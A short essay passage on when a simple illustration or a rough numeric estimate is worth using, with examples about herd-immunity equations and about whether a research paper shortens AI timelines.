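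An illustration is better for showing that something is possible, or for teaching a distinction people often miss. Epstein notes that students learn about herd immunity from epidemic equations that experts know are only approximate, because the equations get the general behaviour right. Similarly, a picture of two curves can teach the difference between a lead in capability and a lead in time. Whoever draws it should still put numbers on the axes first and check that the step called "small" is small. A picture is unsuitable if the audience is going to ask how many weeks a paper takes off AI timelines.

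None of these tools is worth much time when no plausible answer would change the decision. A researcher who would hold back a paper for any shift longer than an hour doesn't need to choose between estimates of 9 hours and 13 days, and neither does one who would publish unless the shift was longer than a month.
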